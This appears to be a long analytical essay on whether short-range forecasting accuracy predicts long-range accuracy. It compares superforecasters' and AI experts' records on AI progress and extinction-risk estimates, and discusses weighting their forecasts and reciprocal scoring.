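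On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

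The superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, and the experts were closer on all four AI questions. In each case the experts had predicted faster technical progress, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This may be part of why the overall scores were nearly equal. Someone who only wants advice about AI could therefore miss important differences by looking at an overall score. Who does better seems to depend on the subject, as with nuclear proliferation and border changes in the 25-year study.

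The four AI rows are limited evidence because rapid progress in large language models lies behind all of them. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for linked questions implies that they carry about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. Both groups' forecasts were also scored over only two or three years, so the results test short-range accuracy on AI, not long-range accuracy. How much weight the results should give to the experts' view of AI risk is a separate question.

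### Whether forecasters always underestimate AI

In an earlier exercise with a similar result, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. They had thought it very unlikely that scores would rise so high so soon.

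Forecasters did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest with the actual results on five benchmarks. The median was basically right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it was 20 percentage points too low.

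After reading explanations written by a few dozen respondents, Epoch's reviewer suspects that one cause of the Cybench error was that people relied on how hard they expected the benchmark to be instead of extending the existing trend. This fits the 2022 tournament, where mechanically extending the trend worked at least as well as people's forecasts. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, or 2025 may have been an easier year to predict. Five benchmarks are too few to tell which, and the survey's median doesn't show whether the people who did well in 2025 had also done well before.

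### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The 2022 tournament also lets us check claim (c), that good short-range forecasters hold certain views about the far future. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of risk by 2100. It also calculated correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of several long-range risks, which were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

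Participants who had been more accurate by 2025 were not noticeably more or less worried about 2100, unlike in the invented example of Ruth, Omar and Lise, where the best short-range forecaster gave transformative AI the lowest probability. The tournament therefore does not support the common claim that better forecasters give lower risk estimates, if "better" means more accurate on these 38 questions. The superforecasters as a group did give lower estimates, but they had earned their title on older questions, mostly about geopolitics.

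Like the last column of that example, these correlations concern beliefs about 2100, so a correlation of zero is not evidence for or against horizon transfer. Even perfect transfer could produce a zero. If the true risk is 5%, good forecasters might cluster tightly around 5% while poor forecasters scatter widely on both sides. Accuracy would then have no correlation with whether someone's estimate was high or low, even though the best short-range forecasters were also the best at long range.

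Giving more weight to the most accurate people would hardly change the group's risk estimate, because accurate and inaccurate people gave similar estimates.

Several things could have hidden a real relationship between skill and belief. The scores come from only 38 partly linked questions, so luck affects them. If their reliability were 0.4, which is a guess, a true correlation of 0.34 would show up as about 0.21, and a study of all 169 participants would have only about an 80% chance of detecting it. Weaker relationships would usually be missed. The scores also pool AI with climate, weapons and energy, and technical optimism helped people on some of these questions and hurt them on others.

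Another reason for the near-zero correlation is that the short-range questions did little to separate people who disagreed about the long range. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. A commenter quotes the original report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. When two camps agree about the near future, their short-range scores will be similar whatever happens. For example, if two people both give a 20% chance that an AI system will pass some test by 2024, both score 0.64 if it passes and 0.04 if it fails, even if one puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the other at 30%. A near-zero correlation is therefore roughly what one would expect even if one of the two had much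 better judgement.

Karger and colleagues interpret the same pattern less favourably to the worried group. If participants had reasoned carefully from shared evidence, their views should have converged during four months of debate, but they didn't. The researchers think a better explanation is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more when no result will soon prove them wrong. The strongly worried participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. If this interpretation is right, even the same person's beliefs about 2100 are less constrained by evidence than their beliefs about 2024, which would be a reason to expect short-range accuracy to be a weak predictor of long-range accuracy. But the argument applies to anyone whose view can't be tested soon, so it should also lower confidence in people who are sure that the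 risk is tiny. The two camps may also have agreed about the short run simply because the worried group expected danger to come late.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general outlook. Estimates can also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when asked for odds ("one in so many") than when asked for a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought that wording would affect the tournament's participants less, since experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would make any relationship between skill and belief harder to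 detect.

Another commenter on the announcement observed that some of the forecasters who stood out in two successive years of a contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter cautioned that the sample is small and confounded by which communities those forecasters belong to. Still, it shows that forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates of AI risk.

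### What the 2030 questions will add

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The AI questions include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the use of nuclear weapons, and public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030.

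Forecasts made in 2022 for 2030 look eight years ahead, so once they resolve, researchers will be able to correlate short-range with medium-range accuracy for the same people on the same subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute aims to make this comparison, which would be evidence about claim (b), at least up to eight years. It also plans to ask whether the best medium-range forecasters hold different views on existential risk, which would again be evidence about claim (c).

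Superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave about 9%.

| Result | Superforecasters, Brier | Experts, Brier | Superforecasters, log | Experts, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does | 0.98 | 0.83 | 4.61 | 2.41 |
| He does not | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If he affirms it, the experts win clearly on the log score. If he does not, both groups score almost perfectly, with the superforecasters slightly ahead. A No would therefore do little to vindicate the superforecasters, however accurate their forecasts were, while a Yes would badly damage their standing on AI. The nuclear war forecasts in the 25-year study were lopsided in the same way.

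Some of the 2030 questions also cover the same quantities as questions that closed in 2024. Someone who thought in 2022 that green hydrogen would soon be cheap was wrong about 2024 and, if the price stays high, will be wrong about 2030 for the same reason. This overlap would raise the correlation between short-range and medium-range accuracy without being much evidence of general skill. A fairer test would leave out pairs of questions that share a quantity, or at least report the result with and without them.

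The 2050 questions are the tournament's first long-range questions. Until they resolve, the tournament can't fully test whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy.

### The expert panel since 2025

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed forecasters much more often, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. About every month, it puts a new set of questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between people. Ranking forecasters by accuracy depends on that disagreement, because people who gave the same forecasts would get the same scores.

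Few of the panel's forecasts have resolved, but the median expert's forecast for one benchmark has already proved much too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast, so the question for 2026 can no longer resolve below 33%.

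The result is less dramatic than the percentages make it look. According to a note under the institute's post, the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three between them. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. The question also resolves on the best score by any model on any of the regularly changing problem sets, so a lucky high score counts permanently and later low scores can't offset it. Forecasters who considered how the question would resolve, as well as how good the models would become, had a reason to forecast a higher score.

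Forecasts also varied a good deal around the median, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by the end of 2030. The institute says it wants to find out which forecasters were most accurate on questions like this one "to see what they believe about other topics". That would be a faster, AI-specific version of the 2022 comparison, with the same limit, since it would again relate accuracy to beliefs.

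The panel could eventually get past that limit, because some questions ask the same people about 2026, 2030 and 2040. One is about the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have a year of experience or less, which stood at about 7%. The median expert expected 7.8% by the end of 2040, and the median superforecaster expected 10%. The 2040 answers look about 15 years ahead, so they will eventually allow a test of horizon transfer on questions about AI's effects. However, one hiring statistic asked about on three dates is a nested question.

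Which group expects faster progress has also varied with the question. In the December 2025 wave, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median superforecaster put artificial general intelligence at 2047 and its median expert at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The term meant AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The three-year difference is small next to the uncertainty, but it doesn't support the view that superforecasters expect AI to arrive later than experts do.

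Another forecast is close to being scored. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than its full report did. By July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems had probably drawn level, but it was less clear whether any had pulled ahead. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For two xAI systems, the figure was about 15%. The institute warned that the results might shift as more questions resolve, and it planned a new round with superforecasters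 for autumn 2026.

The date when AI "beats" superforecasters depends on how large a lead counts and on which questions have closed. A system that matches superforecasters over a few months may not match them over ten years. Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions is as uncertain for AI forecasters as for human ones.

### A ten-year-old survey of AI researchers

The most recent AI forecasts old enough to score over a long horizon date from about 2016. That year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do specific tasks and when it would outperform people at everything.

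The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. The first two dates look reasonable or a little late, since chatbots could write a passable school essay some years before 2026. Other forecasts were far off, in both directions. The typical estimate for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, was around 2050. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which is a different contest but makes 2050 look much too late. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, but robots could not do this by then.

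The survey may help show which tasks are easy to foresee, but it is hard to score because a 50% date alone doesn't show how confident the respondent was. An event that happens three years after that date might be a bad miss for a confident respondent but unsurprising to a very unsure one. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the ten-year answers could now receive Brier scores. Each person answered about only a few of the tasks, so the individual scores would be extremely noisy.

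The larger obstacle is that the survey's respondents were chosen for their publications and had not answered a common set of short-range questions, so there are no short-range scores to compare with their ten-year ones. The survey can show how accurate AI researchers were as a group, which bears on claim (a), but not whether those with the best short-range judgement were also the most accurate over ten years.

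### Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios

People who think long-range AI forecasting is possible often cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and several co-authors published in April 2025, credits the earlier story with anticipating models that reason step by step, controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

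That is an impressive list for 2021, but it is hard to score. The story was a single narrative with few probabilities, so a grader has to decide how confident Kokotajlo was about each detail and how much credit to give for details that were nearly right. Its furthest predictions looked about five years ahead, a medium horizon.

Kokotajlo's story also has a selection problem, like the one in Aldous's tournament, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember the account that turned out well. His story may well have been better than luck would explain, and he deserves credit for making it detailed enough to be proved wrong. The way to test whether it was luck is to score his next forecasts.

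*AI 2027* provides that second test. In early 2026 its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with events and judged that the measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. They had overestimated progress on the measurable quantities, whereas participants in the 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The authors graded their own predictions, although they did publish an unflattering result, and the horizon was under a year.

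Kokotajlo has no widely cited score on a large set of short-range questions that would allow comparison with other forecasters. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions and has also made detailed claims about AI, so he comes closer to what we need to test whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. But he is only one person, and most of those claims can't be scored yet.

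## The argument from a track record to trust on transformative AI

When the 2022 tournament ended, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, cites both figures in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Many people prefer the lower number because superforecasters have a better track record. That argument has six premises, and doubt about any of them weakens it.

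| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Differences in past scores reflect skill | Direct evidence from tournaments |
| The skill lasts | Direct evidence over a year or two |
| It carries over from short horizons to long ones | Thin evidence, mostly about groups |
| It carries over from geopolitics or benchmark scores to transformative AI | Analogy, and mixed results on AI questions |
| It holds for events without precedent and for probabilities near zero | Analogy |
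| The differences in skill are large enough to choose between the disputed estimates | Evidence so far is mostly against |

The same argument can favour the experts, who did better on the AI questions that stood out in 2025. Anyone who trusts their 3% for that reason relies on the same premises.

### Skill that exists and lasts

Tournaments provide good evidence that scores partly reflect skill and that the skill persists from one year to the next. It is less clear that the superforecasters who gave opinions on AI in 2022 were still more accurate than the people who disagreed with them. The original superforecasters earned the title years earlier, while working with able teammates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the experts, who had not been selected for accuracy.

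A defender can answer that some regression to the mean was always likely, and that experts who sign up for months of forecasting are probably better at it than most experts. Superforecasters could also have a moderate lead that the 38 resolved questions don't show. These points are fair, but they only support the claim that superforecasters are good forecasters. Choosing their 0.38% over 3% is justified only if they are better than the particular experts who said 3%.

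### From short horizons to long ones

Nobody has measured whether accuracy on short-range AI forecasts carries over to long-range ones. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists, among the things that would be useful to establish, whether calibration on short- and mid-term forecasts correlates with calibration on long-term ones.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, by the economist Matt Clancy, cites some medium-range evidence from a 2023 study by Rhys, which paid people to forecast the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. Superforecasters' best guesses were about as accurate as those of academics who studied the subject, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that the result was likely to fall in. If that pattern is general, skill at short-range forecasting mostly helps people judge how uncertain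 to be about longer-range questions. That would still be valuable for AI, but it is a narrower skill than knowing what will happen.

The main objection to assuming that short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts is that the next few decades may not resemble the period in which forecasters earned their scores. The Meliorists reply that giving a good record no weight means being certain that the future will be that different.

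The reply is correct, but it establishes very little. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will break with the past so completely that short-range scores become useless as a guide. Suppose also that, if there is no break, the scores would settle the dispute entirely. Without any record, this person would split their trust evenly. With the record, their weight on the better forecasters should be

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%

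So they should lean slightly towards the better forecasters' view, but this is far from adopting it. The reply shows that the weight should be above zero, but not whether it should be small or large.

### From geopolitics to transformative AI

The two groups disagree about transformative AI as well as extinction. Clancy reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance that world economic growth will exceed 15% in at least one year by 2100, while the median AI expert gave a 25% chance.

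Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters have shown their accuracy on geopolitical questions in "regular times". He said there is a case for deferring to people at the frontier of AI if it is changing so quickly that only they understand it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of AI researchers, gives a reason to think experts can foresee AI progress. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but over longer periods progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular. Performance trends in some areas of AI, such as game-playing and computer vision, looked similarly regular, and experts could use them to make predictions. Averaging many experts' answers would improve the forecasts further.

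One problem with this argument is that outsiders can extend a trend line too. In the 2022 tournament, mechanical extrapolation did at least as well as anybody. Knowing a technology also doesn't make someone good at assigning probabilities. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that its participants are not known to have unusual forecasting skill and that their answers changed substantially with question wording.

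Superforecasters' defenders can also argue that geopolitics is more relevant to transformative AI than it seems, because an AI system that threatened humanity would face governments and armies, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how those behave.

A more basic problem for both groups is that questions about benchmarks test beliefs about how fast AI will improve, while much of the dispute is about what happens afterwards. The superforecasters' low estimate doesn't depend mainly on expecting progress to stall. According to the tournament report, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the median superforecaster raised their estimate of extinction from 0.38% to only 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

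A follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern, more sharply, among 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Yet the two groups gave similar probabilities, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. A perfect record of forecasting the speed of AI progress would therefore cover a question on which the groups already agree.

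### Events without precedent

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the tournament's two groups gave similar answers on questions with clear past data, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. Their estimates for a major natural pandemic by 2100 were 8% and 4%. They disagreed much more about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe. Forecasters' track records therefore mostly cover the kind of question on which the groups roughly agree.

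Karger says there is very little research on whether people can forecast low probabilities accurately, because unlikely events rarely happen and so scores barely distinguish one forecaster from another. He adds that people may be bad at telling such small probabilities apart, in which case the true risk could be lower than either group's estimate.

Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much to show which group forecast better. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because their median forecast gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts' gave it 97%.

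Clancy nonetheless sees a reason to expect superforecasters to do better with small risks. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Opinions about AI shouldn't affect estimates of the risk from asteroids, so this suggests that some people are generally gloomier than others.

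That could mean that the worried are too pessimistic or that the unworried are too optimistic. Clancy thinks the first is more likely, because people who are too gloomy about catastrophes may be drawn to studying them, and nothing in their work necessarily corrects them. He sees no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes should do well in tournaments, which penalise general optimism.

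The point about who studies catastrophes is plausible, but the point about correction is weaker for rare events. If someone gives a 0.1% chance to events that really have a 1% chance, only about one in a hundred of those events will happen, and short tournaments contain few such questions. Until a disaster happens, the person who gave it the lowest probability has the best score, as with the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war.

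### Whether the differences are large enough

Even if forecasting skill carries over perfectly from short-range to long-range questions, it can settle the dispute only if one side is clearly more skilled. The 2022 tournament has produced no clear leader so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term assessments are most credible.

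Karger had expected muddled results because the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so short-range questions may not be enough to tell the two apart.

The 22 participants in the follow-up project searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds about AI risk. By Karger's account, the best one was expected to close about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. (He gives slightly different starting figures from the published 20% and 0.12%.)

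One possible reply is that the follow-up measured how much people expected to change their minds, and they may end up changing them more. Many small pieces of evidence can also add up. The overall result may hide a difference on AI in particular, and the four AI questions can show how much that difference might matter.

### First illustration: four AI surprises

The evidence from a set of forecasts can be measured by multiplying the probabilities that each group gave to what happened. On the three benchmark scores and the Mathematical Olympiad result, this gives

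Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

The first number is about 65 times the second, so if the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

They were linked, however. At the other extreme, one could treat them as a single surprise and count the typical ratio once. That ratio is the fourth root of 65, about 2.8, which gives odds of roughly 3 to 1. The correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier gives about 5 to 1.

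The table shows how those odds would change someone's opinion. The last column starts from 25%, the chance Clancy gave in 2023 that the domain experts were right. He was thinking of extinction risk, particularly from biology, so applying his number to AI progress is only illustrative.

| How the four questions are treated | Odds for the experts | Chance that the experts are right, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
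|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65 to 1 | 98% | 96% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 84% | 64% |
| One surprise | 3 to 1 | 74% | 49% |

These numbers are generous to the experts, since the four questions were the biggest surprises. If the two groups had been exactly equal by this measure across all 38 questions, the other 34 would have favoured the superforecasters by 65 to 1 in total. That requires only a small advantage on each, with superforecasters giving about 1.13 times as much probability to what happened. (The institute measured the overall difference in standard deviations, so the true balance may be different.)

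If forecasting skill is general, all 38 questions are relevant, and together they give little reason to prefer either group. If skill depends on the subject, the AI questions are the relevant ones, and the experts did better on those. It is hard to favour the superforecasters consistently, because that would require counting their scores on elections as evidence about AI while setting aside their scores on AI.

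None of this directly establishes the odds of extinction. Someone could accept that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better and still think they overestimate AI's danger.

### Second illustration: averaging the two estimates

People who can't decide between the groups often average them. If w is the weight on the superforecasters, the average chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is

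w × 0.38% + (1 − w) × 3%

The table also shows the result of averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common alternative that lets the smaller number count for more.

| Weight on superforecasters | Plain average | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.13% | 1.52% |
| One half | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Two thirds | 1.25% | 0.76% |
| 95% | 0.51% | 0.42% |

Trusting the superforecasters twice as much as the experts still gives 1.25%, more than three times the superforecasters' own number. To bring the plain average down to 0.5%, one has to put about 95% of the weight on them, which means odds of about 21 to 1. (The other method needs about 87%.)

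The most direct justification for odds like that would be a track record on similar questions. If one group always gave 0.38% and the other always gave 3% to a set of independent events, each event that didn't happen would multiply the odds in favour of the lower group by 1.027. Starting from even odds, it would take about 114 such events in a row to reach 21 to 1, and a single event that did happen would cancel about 78 of them. Nobody has a record like this, and questions about global catastrophe would not be independent anyway.

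The other possibility is a strong record on ordinary questions, together with confidence that it carries over. Let t be the probability that it does, in other words that skill transfers to long horizons, to transformative AI and to unprecedented events. If it doesn't transfer, the record provides no information and the weights stay at 50%. Then even a flawless record supports a weight of at most

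t × 100% + (1 − t) × 50% = (1 + t) / 2

Giving the superforecasters 95% of the weight requires a t of 90%. If the three kinds of transfer are about equally likely, that means being about 97% sure of each, given the others. Someone who is 80% sure of each has a t of about 51%, so they should give the superforecasters at most 76% of the weight, and their weighted average would be about 1%.

The calculation assumes that the record is the only reason to prefer one group. Someone who has read the arguments about AI risk and found them weak could reasonably believe the risk is 0.5% or less. But that belief would depend on their judgment of the arguments, and it would be misleading to present it as what the best forecasters' record shows.

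### Deferring to superforecasters

Clancy is the clearest published example of someone deferring to superforecasters. He studied whether faster science is worth the risk of new biological weapons, and the answer depends partly on whose forecasts of catastrophe he uses. He gave about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right, especially about extinction.

One of Clancy's reasons is the pattern of general pessimism. Another is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this skill put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the people with lower estimates understood their opponents' arguments better. It does not show whether people who predict others' opinions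 well are also more likely to be right about the distant future.

His remaining reason is the record of domain experts. Besides the Rhys study, he cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4, while apparently one attack occurred.

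Clancy admits that this is weak evidence. If attacks are independent and 2.75 are expected, there would still be one or none about 24% of the time. Exactly one attack is about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the midpoints. The exercise also included no superforecasters. Clancy connects it to them by noting that the median superforecaster's estimate is about as low as the experts' 15th to 20th percentile.

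Using his 3 in 4 as a weight on the AI estimates gives an average of about 1%. So Clancy's substantial deference would not support treating 0.38% as the risk from AI. He also wrote before the institute had scored the AI questions.

### Deferring to AI experts

The published case for deferring to AI experts is more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they know the technology and have seen how it progresses. This supports including their forecasts more than preferring them to other evidence, since the paper recommends using them alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts.

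Early results from the 2022 tournament favored the experts. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, while the median superforecaster had expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024. Superforecasters had also predicted that AI would pass a Turing test in 2060, compared with 2045 for the experts, and GPT-4 already seemed close to passing one.

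It is unclear how much expertise the experts had. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he talked to. The organisers had chosen experts for their respectable publications on the relevant risks, a criterion that someone who has never trained a model could meet.

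Selection could have affected both groups, and Karger isn't sure in which direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the problem to take part. Three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the risks weren't real, so the ones who accepted may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Rejecting both groups' numbers

Before the tournament, Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. Afterwards he lowered it to 20–25%, still far above either group's estimate. He took the results seriously, and said they removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts, such as the experts' bad incentives or poor grasp of probability. But he found it hard to defer after reading McCluskey's account of the discussions, in which some superforecasters doubted that an AI could understand causality and many suspected that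 recent progress was hype.

He also saw the problem with his position. He wants people who reject vaccines to trust the experts over their own reasoning, but they think those experts' arguments are bad, just as he thinks the AI experts' arguments are. If his new estimate is treated as a weighted average of his earlier one and the AI experts' 3%, he still gave his own view about 57% to 73% of the weight. That is a lot for one person's judgement, though he was open about doing it.

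The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a series of premises and estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Superforecasters who reviewed the same premises arrived at 1%. For the premise that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity, they gave 5% and he had given 40%. In *Superforecasting the premises*, he writes that he has moved somewhat towards their estimates, but not "heavily".

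The superforecasters' other answers to him were less reassuring than the 1%. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. In the 22-person project, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad AI outcome within 1,000 years, close to the worried group's 40%. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

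Karger declines to choose between the groups and objects to averaging their forecasts, because the truth may not lie between them. He recommends checking whether a decision would change if one group's forecast replaced the other's. If it wouldn't, there is no need to decide whom to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, takes a similar view. It notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check calibration against, and it advises governments to plan for several possible futures, as military planners do for wars they consider unlikely.

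Karger's check can give different answers for the same pair of forecasts, depending on the decision. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%, and experts put it at 12%. A policy that is worth adopting if the chance is at least 1% is justified under both forecasts. If the aim is to keep the risk below 5%, it is already low enough under the superforecasters' forecast but would need to fall by more than half under the experts'.

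## Ways to judge long-range forecasts before they resolve

Some decisions depend on which group is right about 2100 but must be made before then. Researchers have proposed scoring forecasters on substitutes, such as how well they predict each other's forecasts or how well they forecast nearer events that bear on the distant one. These substitutes help in choosing whom to trust only if the people who do well on them are also more accurate at long range.

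### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into separate groups, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve in time, or ever, such as how many people would have died under a different policy. Closeness to other people's forecasts is called intersubjective accuracy.

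Suppose two teams forecast the chance of some disaster by 2100. On the first team, Dina says 2%, Femi says 5% and Carla says 20%. The second team's forecasts are 1%, 2% and 6%, so their median is 2%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median in percentage points, Dina scores 0, Femi 9 and Carla 324. The organiser can rank them the same day, and the ranking won't depend on whether the disaster happens.

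This could still reward accuracy, because Dina doesn't know what the other team will say. If she expects its members to research the question carefully, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they can't communicate.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can also settle on answers that took little effort. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 0, none of them gains by changing their answer. To rule out low-effort answers, the researchers assume that at least one person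 always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer.

The last of these assumptions fails for AI risk. Superforecasters and experts debated it for months in 2022 and stayed far apart, so a careful person has no reason to expect other careful people to agree with them. An expert who believes the risk is 10% should still predict that the median superforecaster will say about 0.4%. The 2022 tournament therefore asked people separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others' forecasts. But the reciprocal score applied only to the predictions, so it didn't directly reward people for making accurate forecasts of their own.

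The researchers also give a mathematical model. Each forecaster studies the question and ends up with an estimate equal to the truth plus a random error, and different people's errors are independent. A forecaster gives weight α to being close to the truth and weight π, which rises with the prize, to being close to everyone else's average. Her best report is

report = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

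Because no forecaster tends to guess too high or too low, each one's own estimate is also her best guess at the average of the others' estimates, so she reports it. A larger prize makes forecasters work harder, which brings the average closer to the truth.

The conclusion changes if everyone's estimate is too low by the same amount, because the average is then also too low and the score favours people who share the error. More forecasters and larger prizes would only make the group agree more closely on the wrong number. In 2022, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, so a shared error about AI is plausible.

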